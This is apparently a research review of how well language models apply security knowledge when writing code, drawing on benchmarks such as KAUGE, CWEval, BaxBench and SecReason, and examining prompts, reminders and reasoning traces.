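| Model | Copilot's code: hit rate | Copilot's code: false-alarm rate | Own code: hit rate | Own code: false-alarm rate | Own vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 96.3% | 77.3% | 36.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.3% | 88.9% | 81.5% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.5% | 88.9% | 60.7% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
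| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.0% | 72.2% | 61.2% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 70.4% | 21.2% | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 25.9% | 29.7% | 12.0% | 28.1% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 25.6% |

Mou and colleagues single out Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-7B as excellent at detecting flaws in their own code, with a recall of 92%. But by this calculation, the two models caught only 21% and 28% of their vulnerable programs, and the 92% reflects how often they passed safe ones.

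For the stronger models, the corrected figures are better evidence of a gap than the headline detection scores. GPT-4o flagged its vulnerable programs about twice as often as its safe ones, and GPT-4 Turbo about three times as often. In 68 of 324 cases (21%), GPT-4o wrote a program that the judge considered vulnerable and later flagged it. Some of those flags will have been luck, since GPT-4o also flagged 37% of the programs that the judge considered safe, and these made up more than half of its 155 flags.

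GPT-4o's hit rate of 77% is close to the 78.7% that five models achieved in the 2026 self-review experiment, on flaws in their own code that a solver had proven. The GPT-4o result adds information about the false alarms that came with that hit rate.

These rates are based on labels from VC-Judge, which disagreed with people on about a quarter of programs. Random labelling mistakes would push the hit rate and false-alarm rate closer together, so GPT-4o may be a better reviewer than it appears. But if GPT-4o tends to make the same mistakes as VC-Judge, its score is too high. Some of the false alarms may also be real flaws of a type that VC-Judge did not check for.

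GPT-4o flagged 96% of Copilot's safe programs but only 37% of its own, which is also puzzling. GPT-4o's code may look cleaner than Copilot's code from 2021, or the researchers may have worded the two requests differently. They give no separate prompt for the self-review. Either way, the false-alarm rate in one test does not reliably predict the rate in another.

The models also did not always fix vulnerabilities they could recognise. When Mou and colleagues asked them to fix their own vulnerable completions, GPT-4o succeeded in 43 of 88 cases (48.9%).

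### KAUGE: security rules in prose and in code

Patir and colleagues built KAUGE (Knowledge-Actuation Unified Gap Evaluation) to test whether models follow rules they can explain. They use "actuation" to mean applying a rule in working code. KAUGE has no code review task, so it compares knowledge of rules with code generation but does not measure detection.

The 6,382 quiz questions come from 456 rules. The OWASP rules mostly concern web applications, while the CERT rules concern C and C++. One question describes a web service that shows a user someone else's profile without checking permissions, and asks whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check.

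Patir and colleagues gave the quiz to four systems: Qwen2.5-14B, two versions of it with extra security training (SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL), and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Average scores ranged from 93.7% to 96.5% on the OWASP rules, 86.6% to 91.1% on CERT C and 86.2% to 89.2% on CERT C++. On both CERT catalogues, all four systems did worst on questions about why breaking a rule causes a vulnerability. The extra security training had little effect on the scores or on this weakness.

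The quiz has limited ability to distinguish good models from better ones. A language model wrote the questions and another checked them. A person reviewed a sample of 100 questions and found the reference answer correct for 93. A model that answered every question correctly could therefore lose several points because of wrong reference answers.

In the writing test, the systems produced one program for each CWEval and BaxBench task. Patir and colleagues report that the joint pass rate was on average 47.9 points below the quiz score on CWEval and 72.9 points below on BaxBench. They call this difference the knowledge-actuation gap. Their averages are hard to reproduce, since a plain mean over the nine combinations of model and method in their main results gives gaps of about 38.6 and 71.8 points.

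| Model and method | CWEval: works | CWEval: works and is secure | CWEval: secure among working | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: works and is secure | BaxBench: secure among working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, neutral prompt | 68.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% | 12.8% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| with a security reminder | 68.1% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 12.2% | 5.1% | 41.7% |
| with recursive criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 75.9% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 54.7% |
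| SafeCoder training | 65.5% | 40.3% | 61.5% | 17.1% | 8.4% | 49.3% |
| PurpCodeRL training | 51.3% | 30.3% | 59.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, neutral prompt | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% | 52.6% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| with a security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 87.8% | 53.8% | 38.3% | 71.1% |
| with recursive criticism | 59.7% | 57.1% | 95.8% | 38.5% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| in the Codex scaffold | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 71.9% |

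### Reminders, self-criticism, training and the Codex scaffold

The security reminder helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini most on CWEval, where it raised the joint pass rate from 60.5% to 72.3%. Twenty tasks went from failing to passing the security tests and six went the other way, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from programs that had already worked but were insecure. The model could evidently write the missing defences, since it did so when given one added instruction. The same reminder raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by about two points.

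In recursive criticism, the model criticises its draft for security problems and then revises it. On both benchmarks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs were more secure with this method than with any other, but the share of its CWEval programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. The joint pass rate fell slightly on both benchmarks, although the change on CWEval was too small to be conclusive.

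The code examples show how a sensible security improvement can make a program fail its task. In one, the program had to list files using the system command `ls -l`, and a malicious file name could inject further commands. After criticism, Qwen2.5-14B replaced the command with code that read the directory directly, which blocked the attack but produced output that no longer matched what the task required. In another, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had to fix a predictable starting value in an encryption routine. It switched to a more modern encryption mode, and the benchmark's decryption code could no longer read the result.

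Patir and colleagues also tried prompts that named the rules relevant to each task. Compared with a neutral prompt, these raised the share of working programs that were secure by an average of 12.4 points across the benchmarks, but lowered the joint pass rate by 1.1 points. As with recursive criticism, the models added defences but wrote fewer working programs.

Security training had mixed results. SafeCoder raised Qwen2.5-14B's joint pass rate on BaxBench from 3.8% to 8.4%, though an appendix gives 4.8% for the same model. On CWEval, SafeCoder made almost no difference, and PurpCodeRL lowered the rate by about 11 points. The study's text describes PurpCodeRL as worse on BaxBench too, but the published figures put it slightly ahead, at 4.6%.

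The Codex scaffold, which lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini work with files, run commands and use a development environment, produced by far the largest improvement. On CWEval, it raised the joint pass rate from 60.5% to 91.6%. Patir and colleagues attribute this to better software construction, reasoning that the model's security knowledge did not change. But they assign the underlying model's quiz score to every method, so their comparison could not have shown a change in knowledge.

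Better construction also can't be the whole explanation. On CWEval, the number of broken programs fell from 18 to four, but working programs with vulnerabilities also fell, from 29 to six. The scaffold did not report failed attacks back to the model, so something else must have made the working code safer. The chance to inspect and revise a draft may have helped, but the experiment did not test this separately.

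### Whether a program contains the expected defence

An exploit test shows whether an attack succeeds but not why, so Patir and colleagues added a check for particular defences. For each of 176 attacks, two language models listed combinations of secure-coding rules that would be enough to stop it, and one of the two then settled their disagreements. For example, a program might stop an attack by following both rules A and B, or rule C alone. The models used the same procedure to judge which rules each working program followed. Combining this judgment with the exploit test gives four possible outcomes, and Patir and colleagues give an example of each.

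The program may follow the rules and stop the attack, which is called "principled success". In a login task, the SafeCoder version of Qwen2.5-14B passed the username and password to the database as separate values instead of inserting them into the query, so an attacker could not change the query.

A program may also be "secure by other means". In a task with a risk of path traversal, the Codex agent's program checked that each file's final location was inside the permitted folder. The attack failed, but the judge marked the rules as not followed because the program used neither a list of allowed names nor a particular way of simplifying the path. Checking the final location is a reasonable defence, so the error here is in the formula.

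A "compliant but vulnerable" program contains a recognisable defence that does not work. One task asked for code that puts a user's value into an HTTP response header, where line breaks would let an attacker add their own headers. The SafeCoder model followed the general advice to validate input, but it checked only that the value was valid UTF-8 text. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack succeeded.

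Finally, an "actuation failure" is a working program with neither the expected defence nor any other protection against the attack. For example, the SafeCoder model put a user's text into a web page without escaping it, so the user could add scripts that would run in other people's browsers.

Patir and colleagues say that this last case is not due to a lack of knowledge, because the model can explain how to escape output. That is plausible, given its high score on the OWASP rules. But they compare average quiz scores with average pass rates, and do not report whether a model whose code broke a rule answered the questions about that rule correctly. A particular failure could therefore still reflect a rule the model didn't know.

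The HTTP header and web page examples would also need different remedies. Reminding the model to validate its input would have helped little in the header task, because the model had already validated it.

There were 1,100 working programs that were secure without the expected defence, and 287 vulnerable programs that contained it. Some of these cases are probably measurement errors. A human reviewer confirmed that 87 of 100 sampled formulas described a sufficient defence, and estimated that about 82% of the judge's overall verdicts were correct. The individual examples are therefore more reliable than the totals.

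### Subtracting a pass rate from a quiz score

The quiz and programming scores behind the 47.9-point and 72.9-point gaps have different scales, so the gaps don't reliably measure how much knowledge fails to reach the code. Many quiz questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right, while random code would pass almost no programming tasks. If guessing scored 50% across the whole quiz, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's 92.3% would be about 85% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On that scale, its gap on CWEval would shrink from 32 points to 24.

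The difficulty of the tasks is also arbitrary. A quiz question tests one rule, while a BaxBench application must implement a whole interface and resist several attacks. A harder quiz would narrow the gap between the two scores even if the models wrote the same code.

Most importantly, the joint pass rate counts code that doesn't work as a failure. That is reasonable for measuring useful output, but broken code says little about whether a model applied its security knowledge. A better approach is to separate broken programs from insecure ones, as another benchmark, SeCodePLT, does according to de Moura and colleagues. The rounded percentages for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with a neutral prompt correspond to these counts:

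| Result | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Works and resists the attacks | 72 (60.5%) | 134 (34.2%) |
| Works but is vulnerable | 29 (24.4%) | 72 (18.4%) |
| Does not work | 18 (15.1%) | 186 (47.4%) |
| All tasks | 119 | 392 |

On CWEval, 29 of the 47 failures (62%) were security failures. On BaxBench, 186 of the 258 failures (72%) were applications that didn't work, and for Qwen2.5-14B that share was about 91%.

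Broken code also explains most of the difference between the benchmarks. Among GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs, 28.7% were vulnerable on CWEval and 35.0% on BaxBench. If its working BaxBench applications had been vulnerable at the CWEval rate, only about 13 more of the 392 applications would have passed. These vulnerability rates are a better estimate of how often the model writes insecure code, but they cover only the tasks it completed, which may be the easier ones.

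Neither model produced a working Rust application with any method. In the Codex scaffold, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini also produced no working Ruby application, although 32% of its Ruby applications worked without the scaffold. Some of these zeros may reflect technical problems rather than the models' coding ability, because Patir and colleagues count missing programs and missing test results as failures.

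The same difficulty affects a broader comparison, *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025). It tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tasks that ranged from recalling facts to creating secure systems. The models answered between 70% and 89% of the multiple-choice questions correctly at the first attempt and were also good at identifying known vulnerabilities, but they did much worse at evaluating and creating systems. The 12 creation tasks came from a graduate course and included threat modelling and security testing as well as coding, and they may simply have been harder. The identification tasks drew on a set of 100 vulnerable programs, which can't by itself give a false-alarm rate.

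### Knowledge scores and secure code across ten models

Correlating the two scores avoids some of the problems with subtracting them, because they don't need to share a scale. Patir and colleagues compared the quiz scores and joint pass rates of ten models and found a rank correlation of 0.71 on CWEval (p = 0.025) and 0.63 on BaxBench (p = 0.056). Models that knew more of the rules tended to write more programs that both worked and were secure, although the BaxBench result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

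Ten models is a small sample, and they are not fully independent, because SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL are both versions of Qwen2.5-14B. Nine had quiz scores within about four points of each other. The exception was CodeLlama-13B, an older model that scored 74.4%. Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.60 and 0.50.

A score near 90% on the knowledge quiz is a very poor predictor of how often a model will produce a secure application. Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.6% on the quiz and GPT-5-Nano scored 90.5%, but their joint pass rates were 41.2% and 58.8% on CWEval, and 3.8% and 34.9% on BaxBench.

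General capability, rather than security knowledge, may explain the correlation. More capable models are likely to do better on a reading test and to write more working code, which raises the joint pass rate even where security is not the obstacle. Correlating quiz scores with the share of working solutions that are secure would be a more direct test, but Patir and colleagues do not report that share for all ten models.

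## Reminders, hints and threat models given before the code is written

If a model knows about a flaw and writes it only because nobody mentioned security, mentioning security should prevent it. Researchers have tested this by adding guidance to the coding prompt, ranging from one sentence asking for secure code to a list of the exact weaknesses the tests will check for. The benefit ranges from almost nothing to nearly doubling the joint pass rate, which is the share of tasks where the model's program both works and is secure. On two recent benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities, even the best joint pass rates are only about 50%.

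### One sentence asking for secure code

In *Capability Without Security*, a July 2026 study, the independent researcher Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval checks short code snippets only for security. In SusVibes, a coding agent builds a feature inside a real open-source project, and each task centres on a vulnerability the project once had. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* describes 200 such tasks from 108 Python projects.

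Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, commissioned and paid for the study. Checkmarx says on its summary page, *The Weather Report*, that Kabanov's organisation kept control of the design, analysis and conclusions.

In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), the models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the target flaw. Prompting them to follow security best practice added just 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks.

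The published accounts disagree about what the 24% to 36% measures. Lagonsin reports it as a share of all answers and Checkmarx as a share of the working code, which would put the joint pass rate between 20% and 34%. The trend is also unclear. Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time* describes the secure share as flat from one generation to the next. But Endor Labs reports that in the original SusVibes tests, the system with the most working code scored 61% on function and only about 10% on security.

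A reminder had a much larger effect in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), which made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities. The agent fills in the affected function, rewrites the affected files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The specifications never mention security, and hidden tests check whether the code works and resists attack. The researchers then reran four models on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

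| Model | Works: neutral prompt | Works: with reminder | Works and is secure: neutral prompt | Works and is secure: with reminder | Secure among working: neutral prompt | Secure among working: with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% | 28% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% | 24% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% | 25% | 41% |
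| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% | 24% | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 111 tasks securely without the reminder and 208 with it. For roughly a hundred tasks, it could write a secure, working program but didn't until it was reminded. This is clearer evidence of a gap between what a model can do and what it does by default than most detection scores, because a model can't pass an exploit test by calling everything vulnerable.

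Even with the reminder, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were vulnerable, as were 73% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack secure-coding knowledge. They did not test that knowledge separately, so the models may just as well have known the defence but failed to see where it applied.

These rates probably overstate how often everyday code is vulnerable, because the researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases. Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the study, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications, although its own results are unremarkable. The researchers did not repeat the test with Claude Fable 5, which had the best joint pass rate without a reminder.

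It's hard to say why one study found gains of 1 to 8 points and the other found gains of more than 15 for three of its four models, because the tasks, models and wording all differ. "Follow best practice" may lead a model to write in a generally careful style, whereas "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" is closer to an instruction to look for flaws. Neither study isolated the effect of the wording. Earlier results are just as mixed. Blain and Noiseux's reminder made little difference, while the one in KAUGE helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini considerably on CWEval and less on BaxBench.

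### Writing a threat model first

A threat model is a list of what an attacker might try against a piece of software and where. Kabanov had models write one before they wrote any code, which raised the share of secure, working solutions to between 43% and 49%. Adding a dedicated security review afterwards raised the share to between 47% and 56%. Judging by the ends of these ranges, most of the improvement came from the threat model, and the review added roughly four to seven points. This comparison is approximate because the press accounts don't give the results by model.

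The extra steps use four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. A developer could use the same amount of computing to generate several versions of the program and pick one, but the published accounts don't mention comparing the two approaches. The threat models may therefore have helped because of their content or simply because the language models did more work.

In Kabanov's test, telling a model to reason harder did nothing for security and halved the number of working solutions, which suggests that extra computing isn't enough by itself. But "nothing for security" could mean that either the number of secure working programs or their share of all working programs stayed the same. Suppose that 90 of 100 programs originally worked and 30 of those were secure, and that the number of working programs then fell to 45. If the number of secure working programs stayed at 30,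 their share would have doubled from a third to two thirds. If their share stayed at a third, the number would have fallen to 15. Neither Lagonsin nor Express Computer specifies which happened.

Kabanov also audited individual failures. In several, the model's planning notes named the exact defence the task needed, but the model still wrote the vulnerable version. Eran Kinsbruner, a vice-president at Checkmarx, calls this "an execution gap" rather than a knowledge gap.

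Those cases show that a written plan doesn't guarantee a defence in the code. They are weaker evidence of knowledge if the plans were long, because a threat model that lists every common attack will include the right defence somewhere, just as a reviewer who flags every program will catch every flaw. The press accounts give neither the number of such cases nor the number of other defences in the notes. Lagonsin mentions that the study identified false positives as a problem for security teams, but gives no false-alarm rate for the review step.

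### Hints that a model writes for itself

A simpler version of this idea is to have the model predict which weaknesses a task might lead to. Yan, Zhang and Vaidya (2025) tried this in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* with eight models from 2023 and 2024. Each model first read a Python task and listed five likely vulnerabilities. It then received the task again with its list and an instruction to avoid those vulnerabilities.

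For comparison, the researchers also wrote prompts that mentioned only the weakness built into the task. One version gave the weakness's CWE number and official name. The other added an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of how the weakness could arise in that program. The table shows the percentage of programs in which CodeQL found the target weakness, for 1,071 tasks from the SeCodePLT benchmark and 121 from SecurityEval.

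| Model | SeCodePLT: neutral | SeCodePLT: own hints | SeCodePLT: weakness named | SeCodePLT: weakness explained | SecurityEval: neutral | SecurityEval: own hints | SecurityEval: weakness named | SecurityEval: weakness explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 25.6 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 12.4 | 22.3 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 18.8 |
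| StarCoder2 15B | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 24.0 | 15.7 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 16.5 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 19.0 | 22.3 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

On SecurityEval, GPT-4o's own list of hints lowered the rate by 12.4 points, compared with 15.7 points when the prompt named the weakness. The model had much of the necessary knowledge and could use it once a separate step prompted for it.

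The hints worked best when they included the right weakness. GPT-4o's five guesses included it for 71% of the SeCodePLT tasks, and on those tasks the rate of insecure code fell from 14.0% to 0.4%. On SecurityEval, which covers many more kinds of weakness, the guesses included the right one only about half the time. The rate fell from 29.0% to 8.1% on those tasks, compared with 22.0% to 18.6% on the rest.

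Wrong guesses may even make the code less secure. When GPT-3.5's list left out the target weakness on SecurityEval, the number of its programs with that weakness rose from 3 to 16 out of 70. Yan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant hints mislead the model. The longer prompt may also have led GPT-3.5 to write fuller programs, which gave CodeQL more to flag. This explanation remains possible because the study did not test whether any of the programs worked.

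CodeQL probably also missed many flaws. It found the target weakness in about a quarter of the programs GPT-4o wrote for SecurityEval from a neutral prompt. When Gong and colleagues added human review and a second scanner, they found three quarters of GPT-4's programs for the same tasks vulnerable. The models are different, but GPT-4o is unlikely to have been that much safer. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from code that no longer matches CodeQL's patterns but still has the flaw.

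A control experiment in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) supports the view that the relevance of security guidance matters. Its method, BRACE, has a language model analyse a task's risks before coding. The control replaced that analysis with guidance about a random CWE. With BRACE, 94.4% of Qwen3-8B's C++ programs and 95.8% of its Java programs counted as safe. With random guidance, the figures were 14.1% and 66.9%, so more text about security is evidently not enough. But 14.1% is so low that the random guidance may have distracted the model, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much BRACE helps.

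Yan and colleagues also tried helping the models after they wrote the code. They gave each model either the raw CodeQL warning and its location, or an explanation of the warning with suggested fixes, again written by GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of programs with any CodeQL finding for the three models that benefited most.

| Model | SeCodePLT: before repair | SeCodePLT: raw warning | SeCodePLT: explained warning | SecurityEval: before repair | SecurityEval: raw warning | SecurityEval: explained warning |
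|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.3 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 19.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 9.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 42.1 | 28.9 | 20.7 |

GPT-4o did better with this feedback than with any of the hints, none of which brought its SecurityEval rate for all weaknesses below 22%. The comparison favours repair, though, because CodeQL both supplied the feedback and assessed the result. The other five models fixed none of their combined 198 flagged SecurityEval programs with either kind of feedback. Yan and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, but a technical fault is also possible, particularly since all five models repaired some of their SeCodePLT programs.

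### Naming the weakness that the tests will attack

BaxBench's more specific reminder lists the weaknesses its attacks target in each scenario, so the model doesn't have to work out which risks matter.

Researchers treat a warning that lists the weaknesses the benchmark tests as an upper bound rather than a realistic prompt, because a developer who asks for a calculator usually doesn't know which attacks are coming. The list also leaves out all other weaknesses, so the model can concentrate on a handful of defences. In real use, a warning that covered every possible flaw would be far longer and mostly irrelevant, and Yan and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant warnings help little.

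The named-weakness prompt is still useful for diagnosis. If a model writes a flaw under a neutral prompt but avoids it when the prompt names it, the model could write the defence but overlooked the risk. If the flaw remains, the cause must be something else.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports BaxBench results, published in October, that compare no reminder, the reminder that names the weaknesses, and a system that supplies security requirements from a curated knowledge base. There are three runs of 28 scenarios each. One calls the model directly, and the other two use a coding agent with the Python web frameworks FastAPI and Flask.

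| Run | No reminder: works | No reminder: works and is secure | Weaknesses named: works | Weaknesses named: works and is secure | Requirements supplied: works | Requirements supplied: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 26 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 23 | 16 | 18 | 15 | 22 | 20 |
| Agent, Flask | 24 | 18 | 19 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Total, out of 84 | 73 | 51 | 58 | 49 | 67 | 58 |

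A supposedly ideal prompt that named the weaknesses raised the secure share of working applications from 70% to 84%, but each run also produced five fewer working applications. Overall, the number that both worked and were secure fell from 51 to 49.

Supplying the requirements produced 58 secure, working applications, nine more than naming the weaknesses did. The improvement came entirely from the direct call and the FastAPI agent, and it could be partly luck because each run had only 28 scenarios. Still, the result shows that "upper bound" applies only loosely. Naming the weaknesses gives the model the best possible information about what the attacks target, but doesn't guarantee the best result, because the model also has to keep the application working.

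KAUGE's prompts naming the relevant rules involved the same trade-off between security and working code. Its general reminder raised the secure share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working BaxBench applications by only six percentage points. *SecPI* (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on BaxBench with a general instruction to write secure code, and between 59% and 69% of their working applications were secure. These figures suggest that naming the weakness improves security more than a general reminder does, but they come from different models, so they can't show exactly how much more.

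The general reminder in Wu and colleagues' experiment changed the share of working programs by at most about three percentage points in either direction, so the loss of working code is not inevitable. A general reminder lets the model choose defences that fit the task, whereas a list of weaknesses may lead it to add a check for each item, and each check could reject a legitimate request. This would explain the difference between the two, but no study has tested it directly.

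### Flaws that a reminder does and does not prevent

With the reminder, the three models it helped in Wu and colleagues' study produced secure, working code for about half of the tasks involving memory safety, file paths or deserialisation (turning stored data back into program objects). Their results stayed among the lowest for information exposure and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach directly, such as a company's internal systems.

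One of the deserialisation tasks shows why some flaws are easy to prevent once a model considers security. The agent has to rebuild a Java service that imports settings, written in a text format called YAML, from an uploaded archive. The YAML library's standard loader lets the file determine which Java objects the program creates, which can give an attacker control of the program. Under the neutral prompt, Kimi K3 used the standard loader, and its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader instead and passed all the tests. Switching to the safe loader takes only a small change on one line and requires no knowledge of the company running the service.

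Memory errors are similar, because a programmer can usually see from the surrounding code that a length needs checking. In the study by Blain and Noiseux, a reminder that mentioned overflow hardly changed the results for memory allocation, which seems to conflict with this. But they tested older models and used a tool that may not detect every form of check.

Information exposure is different because the correct behaviour depends on a policy about which data a response should withhold, and the specifications deliberately leave that policy out. Across six models given neutral prompts, one of 144 attempts at these tasks produced code that both worked and was secure. For request forgery, where the correct behaviour depends on which destinations the code should refuse, three of 126 attempts did.

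Request forgery has a sensible default, since few applications should let strangers reach internal addresses. A model that never considers this has missed something an experienced developer would probably ask about. Some of the information-exposure tasks may have no such default. If nothing in the project indicates that a field is private, a reviewer with the same information couldn't identify the flaw either. Warning the model about "information exposure" would not help much, because it would still have to guess which information to hide. Such failures point to a missing requirement rather than a gap between what the model recognises and what it writes.

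## Reasoning that names a defence the code does not contain

A vulnerable program alone rarely shows whether the model that wrote it overlooked the risk or noticed it and did nothing. Many models write some reasoning before the code, and researchers can search that reasoning for mentions of security. In both small code models and recent reasoning models, it often names a defence that the program lacks.

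### Four small models and 166 requirements

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) tested four open code models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 166 sections from eleven public requirements documents for software such as a password manager, a police case system and a web store. For each section, a model planned up to five C++ functions and then wrote them one by one. Before writing each function, it had to explain in three to six short steps how it would implement the function and why.

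The researchers ran every section twice. The neutral prompt began "Write C++ code". The other replaced this with a security reminder that asked for secure, defensive code and mentioned input validation, memory safety and safe resource handling.

| | Neutral prompt | Security reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps on core security topics | 7.1% | 18.1% |
| Functions with a recognisable check | 22.9% | 39.2% |
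| Same, where the reasoning mentions a check | 33.5% of 966 | 49.9% of 1,372 |
| Same, where the reasoning mentions none | 12.9% of 1,016 | 16.7% of 648 |
| Functions that are empty or stand-ins | 27.8% | 28.5% |

The core topics are validation, memory and resources, threats, and prevention. The share was still 16.2% after the researchers deleted phrases that repeated the reminder, so little of the increase came from copying it.

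The share of functions with a check also rose, from 23% to 39%. If the models had implemented checks at the old rates, the extra mentions in the reasoning would have raised it only to about 27%. Most of the rise occurred because the code more often contained a check when the reasoning mentioned one. Even so, the researchers' test found no check in half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one, compared with two thirds under the neutral prompt.

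The models also added security content rather indiscriminately. It rose by 9.8 percentage points for requirements involving things like passwords or permissions and by 11.2 points for all the others. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, but they provide no evidence that the models were responding to the risks of each requirement. The share of steps that referred to something concrete in the code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%.

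One function for a video search engine was supposed to validate a website's HTML. The reasoning of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and suggested libraries for the job. The function it wrote contains comments and the line `return true`, so it approves every page.

### What the word-matching test misses

Mahmud and colleagues used word and pattern matching to decide whether the reasoning mentioned a check and whether the code contained one. They counted the reasoning as mentioning a check if any step used a term such as "validate", "verify", "ensure", "check if", "null" or "bounds". They counted the code as containing one if it had, for instance, a test for a null or empty value, a comparison of sizes, an exception, or an `if` that compares two values and then returns early.

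This can make the mismatch look too large. "Ensure the total is correct" counts as mentioning a check, although it may not refer to one. The researchers had dropped "ensure" from their list of security words because two human annotators found it too generic, but kept it here. The code test would probably also miss validation that a function hands off to a separate routine.

Other errors make the mismatch look too small. The test counts any check it recognises, even if the reasoning named a different one. If the reasoning mentions checking a password's length, the function passes even if it checks for an empty user name instead. An ordinary search with `find()` also counts as a check. Mahmud and colleagues did not compare this part of their test with human judgment, so nobody knows which errors dominate, and "about half" is only a rough figure.

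The size of the models is a bigger obstacle to generalising. Depending on the model and prompt, only 1% to 22% of the sections compiled, and more than a quarter of the functions were empty or placeholders. A model that can't reliably write the function may leave out the check for the same reason. The comparison excluded empty functions, but not half-finished ones like the HTML example.

Larger models may also follow their reasoning more closely. With the reminder, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B wrote a recognisable check in 55% of the functions where it mentioned one, compared with 34% for the 1.5B version. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but we clearly can't assume these results hold for a model many times larger.

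### Reasoning models on CWEval and SecCodeBench

Reasoning models produce a long reasoning trace, unprompted, before their final answer. In *SecReason*, researchers from Singapore Management University and the University of Alberta collected these traces from six open-weight models on 97 tasks from CWEval and 76 from SecCodeBench, which also combines functional tests with live attacks. They left out GPT and Gemini models because OpenAI and Google release only summaries of the reasoning.

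| Model | Insecure share of working code: CWEval | Insecure share of working code: SecCodeBench | Tokens after the draft: CWEval | Tokens after the draft: SecCodeBench | Vulnerable drafts fixed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35.6% | 61.0% | 1,472 | 1,811 | 5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 34.9% | 61.3% | 627 | 708 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.5% | 52.4% | 6,028 | 5,147 | 25 |
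| MiniMax-M3 | 26.1% | 61.1% | 343 | 325 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.2% | 42.6% | 217 | 253 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 19.1% | 44.3% | 229 | 203 | 4 |

The researchers searched each trace for words containing "secur" or "vulnerab". The published percentages imply that such words appeared in the traces for 108 of the 324 insecure programs (33%) and 245 of the 564 secure ones (43%). Code tended to be somewhat safer when the reasoning mentioned security, but 31% of the programs with such a mention were still insecure, compared with 40% of those without one. For individual models and benchmarks, the share of insecure programs among those with a mention ranged from 5.4% to 61.1%.

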